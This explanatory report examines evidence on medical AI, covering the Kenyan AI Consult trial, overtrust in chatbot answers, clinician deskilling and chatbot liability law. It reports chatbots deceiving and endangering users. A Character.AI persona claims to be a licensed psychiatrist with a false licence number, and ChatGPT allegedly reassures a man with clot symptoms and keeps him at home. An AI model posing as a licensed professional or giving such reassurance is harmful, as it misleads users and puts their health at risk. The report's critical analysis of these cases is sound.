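The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the combined figures make it look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, and their separate estimates for each clinic favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. The adjusted figure is therefore more reliable. But each clinic had few failures, and an adjustment this large is only sound if the model captured the differences correctly.

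The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, its senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

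### Better notes, and perhaps better care

The tool had clearer effects on intermediate results. Physicians on the panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. Clinical officers with AI Consult did better on all three, with odds ratios of about 1.7. Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, less than the average $0.15 fall in spending on antibiotics.

However, the reviewers judged the officers' written records, and the software let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into them. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the records and not in the care. The tool made no clear difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, which gives some support to this explanation.

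Clinical officers also often disregarded the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and found 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of those 1,000 decisions were justified. Even with training and the advice in front of them, the officers had some of the same difficulty acting on it as the Oxford participants.

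An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda looks more favourable. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without a nearly identical version of AI Consult. Independent physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But those errors were counted in the record, and patients' own reports of recovery showed no significant difference. Similarly, the later trial took patients' health as its main result and found a benefit too small or too uncertain to confirm. The later trial was also more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

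In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researcher Alastair Denniston explains why better decisions may not show up in patients' health. Much of primary care involves common conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Penda also had regular audits and feedback before it introduced AI Consult, which left less room for improvement.

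### What carries over to people at home

The Kenyan result does not show that a chatbot is safe for someone using it alone. AI Consult worked from the notes of a trained person who had examined the patient and could reject the 4 per cent or so of advice that was bad. Njeri's patient got his diagnosis because she had a stethoscope and knew what a murmur meant. A parent who typed "fever and a stuffy nose" into a chatbot would not have mentioned a heart rate that nobody had measured. The clinics could also prescribe treatment or refer the patient at the same visit, so staff could act on a diagnosis right away.

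The trial excluded people who needed emergency care when they arrived, but a consumer tool has to handle such cases. Under-triage, the most dangerous error in consumer tests, rarely arises once a patient is with a clinician. The trial's low rate of serious events (17 hospital admissions or deaths without the tool and 14 with it) is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot advises someone to stay at home.

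Health outcomes are hard to measure among chatbot users too. Most people who ask a chatbot about symptoms have something minor, so serious outcomes will be rare, and a small study that finds no harm proves very little. Sample size is less of a problem for the companies than for Penda, since 139,000 people is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly health users. Finding out what happened to those people is harder. The Kenyan researchers telephoned their patients and had physicians judge each case, while a company that sees only the conversation doesn't know whether the user recovered.

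The size of the possible benefit may not carry over to people who would otherwise have no advice. AI Consult had to improve on a clinician who was already doing a reasonable job. A good answer could matter much more to someone without a clinician, but a bad one could also matter more, because no clinician would be there to catch it. Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford University who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that he is most excited about better access to care, which the trial didn't measure.

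## Do users gain medical knowledge or only answers?

When no clinician is there to catch a bad answer, the user has to judge it alone. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the cough and fever to see a doctor today because she may have pneumonia. That answer may save her life. If she also learns that breathlessness at rest makes such a cough worrying, she can watch for it next winter, or in her children, and object if a chatbot overlooks it, so medical expertise has spread a little. Otherwise, she has only moved her trust from a person to a machine and will need the machine again next time.

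### Relying on people who know more

Philosophers speak of epistemic dependence when someone believes a claim on the strength of evidence that only other people have. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is often rational. A layperson who accepts an expert's claim has not done the research, may be incapable of doing it, and may not even follow the expert's reasons, but the belief is still rational if the layperson has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Nobody has time to gather the evidence for everything they believe, and Hardwig thought that people who tried would end up with cruder beliefs than those who deferred. He concluded that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make his own diagnosis.

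Hardwig's argument counts against the hope that patients can become their own doctors, but it doesn't show that a chatbot deserves the same deference as an expert. His experts earn trust through long and systematic inquiry, and any chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. An LLM has examined no patients and run no trials. Any sound advice it gives comes from doctors and researchers whose writing was in its training data, and the user usually can't tell which ones, or whether the model has combined their work correctly. Her only good reason to trust it would be that it has usually been right in cases like hers.

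Jennifer Lackey asks for less deference than Hardwig did. She treats an expert as an adviser whose word is strong evidence, to be weighed with whatever else a person knows. That suits medicine, because patients know things their doctors don't, such as how the pain has changed since yesterday and which side effects they would put up with. Patients also don't need much medical knowledge to make their own decisions. A man considering a vasectomy needs to know that it will make him infertile, but not how sperm are produced. On this view, a tool gives users enough understanding if they can connect its advice to their own circumstances and notice when it doesn't fit.

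The social critic Ivan Illich objected to people depending on doctors, even when the doctors were right. In *Medical Nemesis* (1975) he argued that medicine had become a threat to health. Treatment injured some patients, he said, and the profession had turned ordinary parts of life into medical matters, leaving people less able to cope with pain, illness and death by themselves. Illich's followers might welcome chatbots for weakening the profession's hold on medical information. But a service that answers questions about every ache at any hour could also make people seek expert opinion more often. By Illich's standard, chatbots would succeed if users eventually managed more of their minor illnesses without asking anyone.

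### Whose answers deserve trust

Patients have always relied on doctors they couldn't check, so dependence alone is no objection to a chatbot. But patients do need good grounds for trusting one source over another. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what qualifications they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

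Judged by qualifications, a doctor is easier to trust than a chatbot, because the doctor has passed examinations and holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw. The quality of the argument is little help in judging a chatbot, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Agreement between sources is more useful, and Hugo Campos relied on it when he compared several chatbots' answers about his father's rash. But Goldman pointed out that agreement adds little unless the experts reached their views independently, and models that learned from much of the same text can share a mistake. Campos also wrote to medical professionals he knew, which was a better check but is not available to patients without such contacts.

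Evidence of past performance could favour the software, since researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, which nobody does with a family doctor. However, as the accuracy tests showed, those results may not apply to a user's own conversation with the current version.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in NEJM AI in 2025, tested this with 300 adults recruited online. They took 150 questions that patients had sent to HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or not accurate. The researchers classed 56 per cent of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low, then drew 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by doctors.

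In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, about what chance would produce, and were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the second, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing the source.

| Average rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
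|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trusted it (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Felt they understood it (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants accepted nearly nine in ten of the inaccurate answers. They also felt they understood those answers better than the doctors', so feeling that you understand medical advice is a poor sign that it is sound. For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds careful but points the patient towards the wrong operation.

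The study is weaker evidence of harm than its title suggests. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe", so the group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers they were sorting. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors on HealthTap wrote hurriedly, sometimes with spelling mistakes, which may have made participants trust them less. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, so none of them followed any advice.

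Participants in a third experiment saw answers labelled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference overall, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had given them. A notice that AI wrote the reply may therefore lower trust in good advice without making people better at spotting bad advice.

GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, cites polling in which more than half of American adults were not confident that they could tell true from false chatbot information, while almost a third trusted chatbots for reliable health information. Many people know that chatbot errors can be hard to spot, but that doesn't help them judge a particular reply.

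### Do training and explanations help?

Medical experience made doctors harder to mislead in one experiment, but it did not fully protect them from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes how 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. Researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Real systems err far less often than this simulated one did, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often it misleads them in practice.

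Training in AI may not be enough either. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult an LLM about six written cases. Half of them received suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors for three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. When 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Like the Oxford participants, who often missed the right condition when it was on their screens, the physicians with GPT-4 did not use the better answers available to them.

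Sánchez warns that explanations of an AI system's answers can raise trust without improving judgement. Many are approximations produced after the system has reached its answer, and different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps most when users can easily check its output. A doctor can look again at a spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much reasoning as making one.

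The same idea could apply to patients. A paragraph on the causes of rashes gives a parent nothing to check. If she is told to press a glass against the rash, because a rash that doesn't fade can be a sign of meningitis, she has a test she can carry out and remember, although a rash that fades doesn't rule the disease out. None of the studies above compared these two kinds of explanation with ordinary users, so it is unknown whether people judge better with the second kind.

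### Does health literacy rise with use?

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. A direct test would measure it before and after several months of chatbot use and compare the change with the change in people who did not use one. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Hutnyan writes that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients' own use of chatbots, and lists better health literacy among the possible benefits they have yet to investigate.

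The closest evidence comes from *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* (Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues, 2026), which describes interviews with 18 people who used the symptom checker Ada in the AkuSym trial in Berlin. Many said its questions helped them reflect on their symptoms and put them into words. This is useful because the Oxford participants often left out important information. Others found the language of Ada's report too technical or doubted that they had entered their symptoms correctly. Some thought only a doctor could decide which of the suggested conditions applied to them. The participants had used the app for at most ten minutes, and the researchers asked for their impressions but did not test what they had learned.

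Schorr and colleagues also point to a website that the Dutch College of General Practitioners launched in 2012 to explain health problems in plain language. Two years later, people were using 12 per cent less healthcare. This figure measures the use of services, not understanding, but it suggests that plain written information can change what people do without a personalised reply.

Personalised replies can limit what users learn. Barnhart argues that people phrase questions to fit what they already believe, and that a chatbot adapts its answer to the phrasing. Someone who asks whether her headaches could be stress may learn more about stress without getting better at judging whether it is the cause. ChatGPT has also given contradictory answers to the same question when it was worded differently. Barnhart presents the effect on users of ChatGPT Health as an expected risk, not a measured one.

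Any gains in medical knowledge will probably be uneven. In a study of emergency patients that Schorr and colleagues cite, 203 of 468 (43 per cent) had low digital literacy. They were older and frailer than the rest and had been in hospital more often in the previous year. The patients with the most health problems were therefore the least equipped to learn about them from software.

### What changes in the consultation

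The AkuSym trial found little sign that its app left patients better prepared for consultations, as supporters expect, or caused more arguments, as many doctors expect. The interviews help to explain why, since 16 of the 18 patients said that neither they nor the doctor had mentioned the app's report. Some forgot, some thought the doctor was too busy, and others saw no need because the doctor's view seemed plausible. Only three felt that using the app had affected the conversation, mostly because it reassured them or gave them something to compare with the doctor's opinion. Doctors were free to ignore the report, and some didn't read it. The trial therefore shows what happens when a hospital provides an app without requiring doctors to use its report, but not what would happen if doctor and patient went through the report together.

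Earlier studies of symptom checkers had mixed results. In one pilot, patients and staff found the Ada app easy to use and thought it helped them communicate, but the app's maker paid for the study and employed some of the researchers (Scheder-Bieschin, Blümke and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Emergency Department Patient-Physician Conversation Through an Artificial Intelligence Symptom-Taking Tool*). In Italian general practices, patients liked a symptom checker, but their doctors doubted that it would reduce unnecessary visits.

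Open conflict between patients and doctors seems uncommon so far. Campos and colleagues note that up to half of Americans look for health information online, with no evidence that this has damaged their relationship with their doctors. The Berlin patients still trusted doctors more than the app, largely because a doctor can see, hear and examine them. Some feared that doctors would have to spend appointments calming patients alarmed by a report or explaining why a suggested disease didn't apply, but none had experienced this.

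A chatbot may cause more friction than these findings suggest. The Berlin interviews ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. Ada gives a short list of conditions, while a chatbot can go through a patient's own test results, argue for a diagnosis and draft objections to the doctor's view. This may help the patient if the chatbot is right, but if it is wrong, the doctor has to correct a conclusion that the patient feels she understands. The GPT-3 ratings suggest that this feeling is easy to produce.

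### Are clinicians losing skill?

Patients who can't judge an answer can still ask a doctor, but that protects them less if doctors who work with AI become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

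Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covers only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the change and 648 in the three months after. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average. Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

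The fall may have other causes. More patients in the later group were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the researchers adjusted for this. But it is unclear how staff chose which patients to examine without AI once they had it. If they saved the software for patients who seemed likelier to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the rest. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The researchers described the study as designed to generate hypotheses in a published reply to letters about it.

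Later studies have not confirmed the loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

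| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better with AI and returned to about their starting level without it. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed, but their results are compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, so a large loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The trial also can't show the effects of years of use, because most of the doctors did only about a hundred examinations with the software.

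A longer study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the study's researchers had developed the software. Sánchez's review (October 2026) identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill loss, so it makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

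Researchers also disagree about what a decline would mean. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation": doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and give their attention to other tasks. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails, for example by scheduling regular sessions with it switched off. Trainees are a harder case because they don't have an experienced doctor's habits to fall back on, and another letter in the same exchange warns that they may learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

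### Why this matters to the public

AI often improves care while it is in use. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A patient would reasonably accept some loss of doctors' unaided skill for these gains.

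The danger comes when the software is wrong. One researcher told the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects expert comment for journalists, that a biased system could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of certain cancers without AI, but only 39 per cent when they used AI that had failed to mark them. The readers seem to have looked less carefully because the marks were missing.

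Consumers are affected when doctors rely on the same chatbot as their patients, because a doctor is the usual check on its answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot misses a serious illness in 10 of every 100 patients who have one, and that a doctor working independently also misses one in ten. Together they would miss one in ten of the chatbot's 10, or 1 patient. If the doctor instead consults the chatbot and accepts its wrong answers half the time, the doctor would miss 5 of those 10 patients by agreeing with it and one in ten of the other 5, for a total of 5.5.

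If the doctor's unaided skill also declined, so that she missed one in five, the total would rise only to 6. In this example, a shared source of error does far more damage than lost skill. The size of the effect depends on how readily doctors defer to the AI, which they don't always do. Kenyan clinical officers, for example, ignored almost a quarter of the red alerts that reviewers examined. But a patient who takes a chatbot's answer to a doctor for a second opinion may not know whether the doctor has consulted the same model.

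## Who answers for wrong advice?

A doctor who repeats a chatbot's mistake is still responsible for it. The patient can request the medical notes, complain to the doctor's licensing body, and sue. If the patient wins, an insurer will usually pay. Someone who gets the same mistake directly from the chatbot has a much less certain claim against a company that denies giving medical advice.

### A doctor's duties and an owner's

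Once a doctor takes someone on as a patient, the law requires her to act with the skill and care of a reasonably competent doctor in the same position. Lawyers call this the standard of care. She can meet it and still be wrong. If she examines the woman with the cough and fever, finds her breathing and oxygen level normal and explains which changes should bring her back, she has probably met the standard even if pneumonia sets in overnight. She probably hasn't met it if she never asks about breathlessness.

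| | Doctor | Owner of a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence, which a regulator can withdraw | None, unless the product counts as a medical device |
| Test of conduct | The standard of care, which other doctors give evidence about | General law on negligence, unsafe products and misleading claims |
| Records | Must keep notes and show them to the patient | Keeps conversations under its own policy |
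| Insurance | Usual, and compulsory in the UK | No duty to insure against medical claims |
| Complaints | Licensing body, hospital or clinic | The company itself, or a consumer-protection agency |

Doctors get some protection in return. California, for example, limits what a patient can recover for pain and suffering from a negligent doctor, and the limit doesn't cover software companies.

According to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a doctor who approves an AI assessment without thinking it through can be negligent, and an institution that authorises an AI tool has to supervise it. A patient who uses a hospital's chatbot therefore has someone to sue on familiar grounds, while a person who uses ChatGPT at home has only OpenAI to sue.

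### A user who was told to wait

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026, testing what a person can recover for wrong medical advice from a chatbot. The court has not yet decided whether his account is true. He says that in June 2024 he began asking GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, about long-standing health problems. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of his complaint, the chatbot told him he had dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and drew up a "personalized recovery plan". He also alleges that it repeatedly assured him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious.

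Quartz (2026) reports that Winters was allegedly told to stay at home, rest in a recliner and seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. FindLaw quotes a message to him that read, "your current careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future." On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. Tenderness in the groin can be a sign of a clot in the leg, which can travel to the lungs. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

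Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for care, diagnosis or treatment (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*, 2026).

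### What the terms of use disclaim

OpenAI's terms of use for Americans tell users not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice. They also cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is larger, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent.

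Courts don't enforce every such term. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign away his right to sue for negligence before admitting him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. Winters could argue that people who turn to a chatbot because they can't get a doctor are in a similar position. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT, unlike a hospital, doesn't offer treatment.

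OpenAI also restricts how people may use its products. *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, a post on the law firm Hooper Lundy's blog, describes a policy of 29 October 2025 that prohibits people from using ChatGPT to provide medical advice. Ten weeks later OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The two are formally consistent, because the policy governs customers who advise other people, while the health feature gives users information about themselves. Users may not notice this distinction when ChatGPT names a condition and recommends rest.

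### What he has to prove

Matthew Bergman, one of Winters' lawyers, compares ChatGPT to a physician guilty of malpractice in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. But malpractice law depends on a relationship between doctor and patient, which OpenAI denies having with anyone. Winters has instead brought eight claims that don't need one. The main ones are:

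- **Defective design.** ChatGPT was unsafe as built. Under strict liability, he wouldn't have to show that OpenAI was careless.
- **Negligence.** OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.
- **Failure to warn.** The safety notices became rarer as the conversations went on.
- **Unlicensed practice.** OpenAI broke California's licensing laws, including a recent one on AI. Breaking a law meant to protect people from this kind of harm can itself establish negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se.

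The design claim raises an old question about whether information can be a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. The court distinguished earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated like the charts. A chatbot produces sentences, as a book does, but people also use it as they would a chart, to assess their situation and act on the result.

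A May 2025 ruling left room for both views. A federal judge in Florida allowed a suit to proceed over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Winters' lawyers have therefore based much of their case on design. They say that OpenAI built the chatbot to keep him engaged, and that it had acknowledged the risk of "emotional overreliance" in its own report on GPT-4o before he was hurt.

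Winters must also show that the advice caused the injury, which would be hard in an ordinary case of under-triage. If, to use invented figures, a properly warned user had a 70 per cent chance of going to a doctor, and the doctor had a 65 per cent chance of finding the clot in time, good advice would have had about a 46 per cent chance (0.70 × 0.65) of preventing the embolism. A civil court usually requires more than 50 per cent. Winters can also argue, as most such users could not, that the chatbot's plan helped to cause the clot as well as delaying its discovery, because doctors who treated him attributed the embolism to weeks of lying still.

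Winters is suing three OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he accuses of personally neglecting safety. OpenAI is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software, because since January 2026 California has barred companies from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Winters wants money and a court order making ChatGPT refuse to diagnose and automatically end conversations in medical emergencies. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o and suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it.

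### When software becomes a medical device

An auditor would already have examined the product if the law classed it as a medical device. American law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that use from advertising and design, but the maker's description carries great weight. The same sensor can be a wellness gadget or a medical device depending on what its maker says it does.

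FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to safety. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if the estimate is intended only for wellness. The messages below are invented examples that illustrate this limit.

| Message to the wearer | Can it be a wellness product? | Reason |
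|---|---|---|
| "Your readings are outside the usual wellness range. Seeing a health professional may help." | Yes | Names no disease and gives no diagnosis |
| "Your readings suggest hypertension." | No | Names a disease |
| "Ask your doctor to raise your dose." | No | Guides treatment |

According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026), the FDA sent a warning letter in 2025 to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, over a blood-pressure feature the agency had not authorised. Within months, the FDA's guidance allowed for features of that kind.

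The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with the rules on review before sale, labelling, manufacturing quality or injury reporting. The agency adds that falling under this policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of software. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, so the FDA cannot regulate it as a medical device. Software that links lifestyle to a disease such as diabetes is protected only by the FDA's promise not to enforce the rules, which the agency could withdraw.

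A chatbot that discusses symptoms names diseases constantly, so this policy doesn't fit it well. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains an exemption for software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for themselves. Software for patients cannot qualify, presumably because laypeople would struggle to review the reasons.

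Makers' disclaimers and an older FDA policy on mobile apps also keep consumer tools on sale. The policy lists products the agency doesn't intend to regulate actively, including software that turns a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions, with advice on when to see a doctor. That describes a symptom checker, but it is much less clear that it describes a chatbot that reads hospital records and argues for a diagnosis.

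The January documents did not settle the matter. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects missing from the decision-support guidance. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that neither document mentions AI specifically, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as ways to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They also call it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without public comment. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has been considering whether generative AI tools for mental health need review before sale, but general medical chatbots are a wider category.

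The FDA regulates heart-monitoring watches more strictly than chatbots. It counts software that detects irregular rhythms in an ECG as a device, and it reviewed Apple's heart features before they went on sale in 2018. The watch looks for one rhythm disorder, yet chatbots that will discuss any disease have not passed a similar review. This approach makes some sense because a specific claim is easier to test than an open-ended conversation, but it also gives companies a reason to claim less than their products do.

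### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law also starts from a product's purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, and officials look for that intention in labels, instructions and advertising. General-purpose and wellbeing software isn't covered. Software that counts as a device faces a stricter test than in the United States. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. A company that openly sells a symptom checker pays for that assessment, while a general chatbot with a disclaimer can answer the same question without one.

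The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency and AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, the duties may not apply to a general chatbot that isn't a medical device.

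The new Product Liability Directive may matter sooner. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, once each country has written it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the maker liable for defects that arise from later updates under its control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company cannot contract out of this liability, so a $100 limit would not protect it.

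The directive still excludes information as such. The EU's highest court set that limit in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a bad skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong advice is a fault in the software or bad information delivered by it, much as American judges must decide whether the chatbot is more like the mushroom book or the chart.

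British device rules are older than the EU's current ones, and they have let makers put much diagnostic software in the lowest-risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said since 2022 that it plans to raise the classification, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But an injured user might have to prove negligence, because Britain's law on defective products dates from 1987 and may not cover software supplied on its own.

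### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

American states license doctors, and some now apply those laws to software. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account and chose "Emilie", a character that users could find by searching for "psychiatry". He said he felt sad, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression, offered to book an assessment and said that deciding whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with "Emilie" about 45,500 times.

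Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was hurt. The state therefore avoids the causal argument that Winters faces, though it is seeking an order to stop, not compensation. Brown (2026) argues in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing and consumer-protection laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people, so states needn't wait for new statutes. Newsday (2026) treats whether those laws apply to AI as an open question.

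The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter sometimes had to write the description that produced a doctor, so the test shows that the sites permit the deception but does not measure how often users encounter it by accident.

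*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California forbids AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Such rules are better suited to characters like "Emilie" than to ChatGPT, which can state that it is not a doctor and still offer a diagnosis.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The task is narrow, since a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But unlike a ChatGPT user, the patient knows who will pay if the renewal is wrong.

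### Other lawsuits and enforcement

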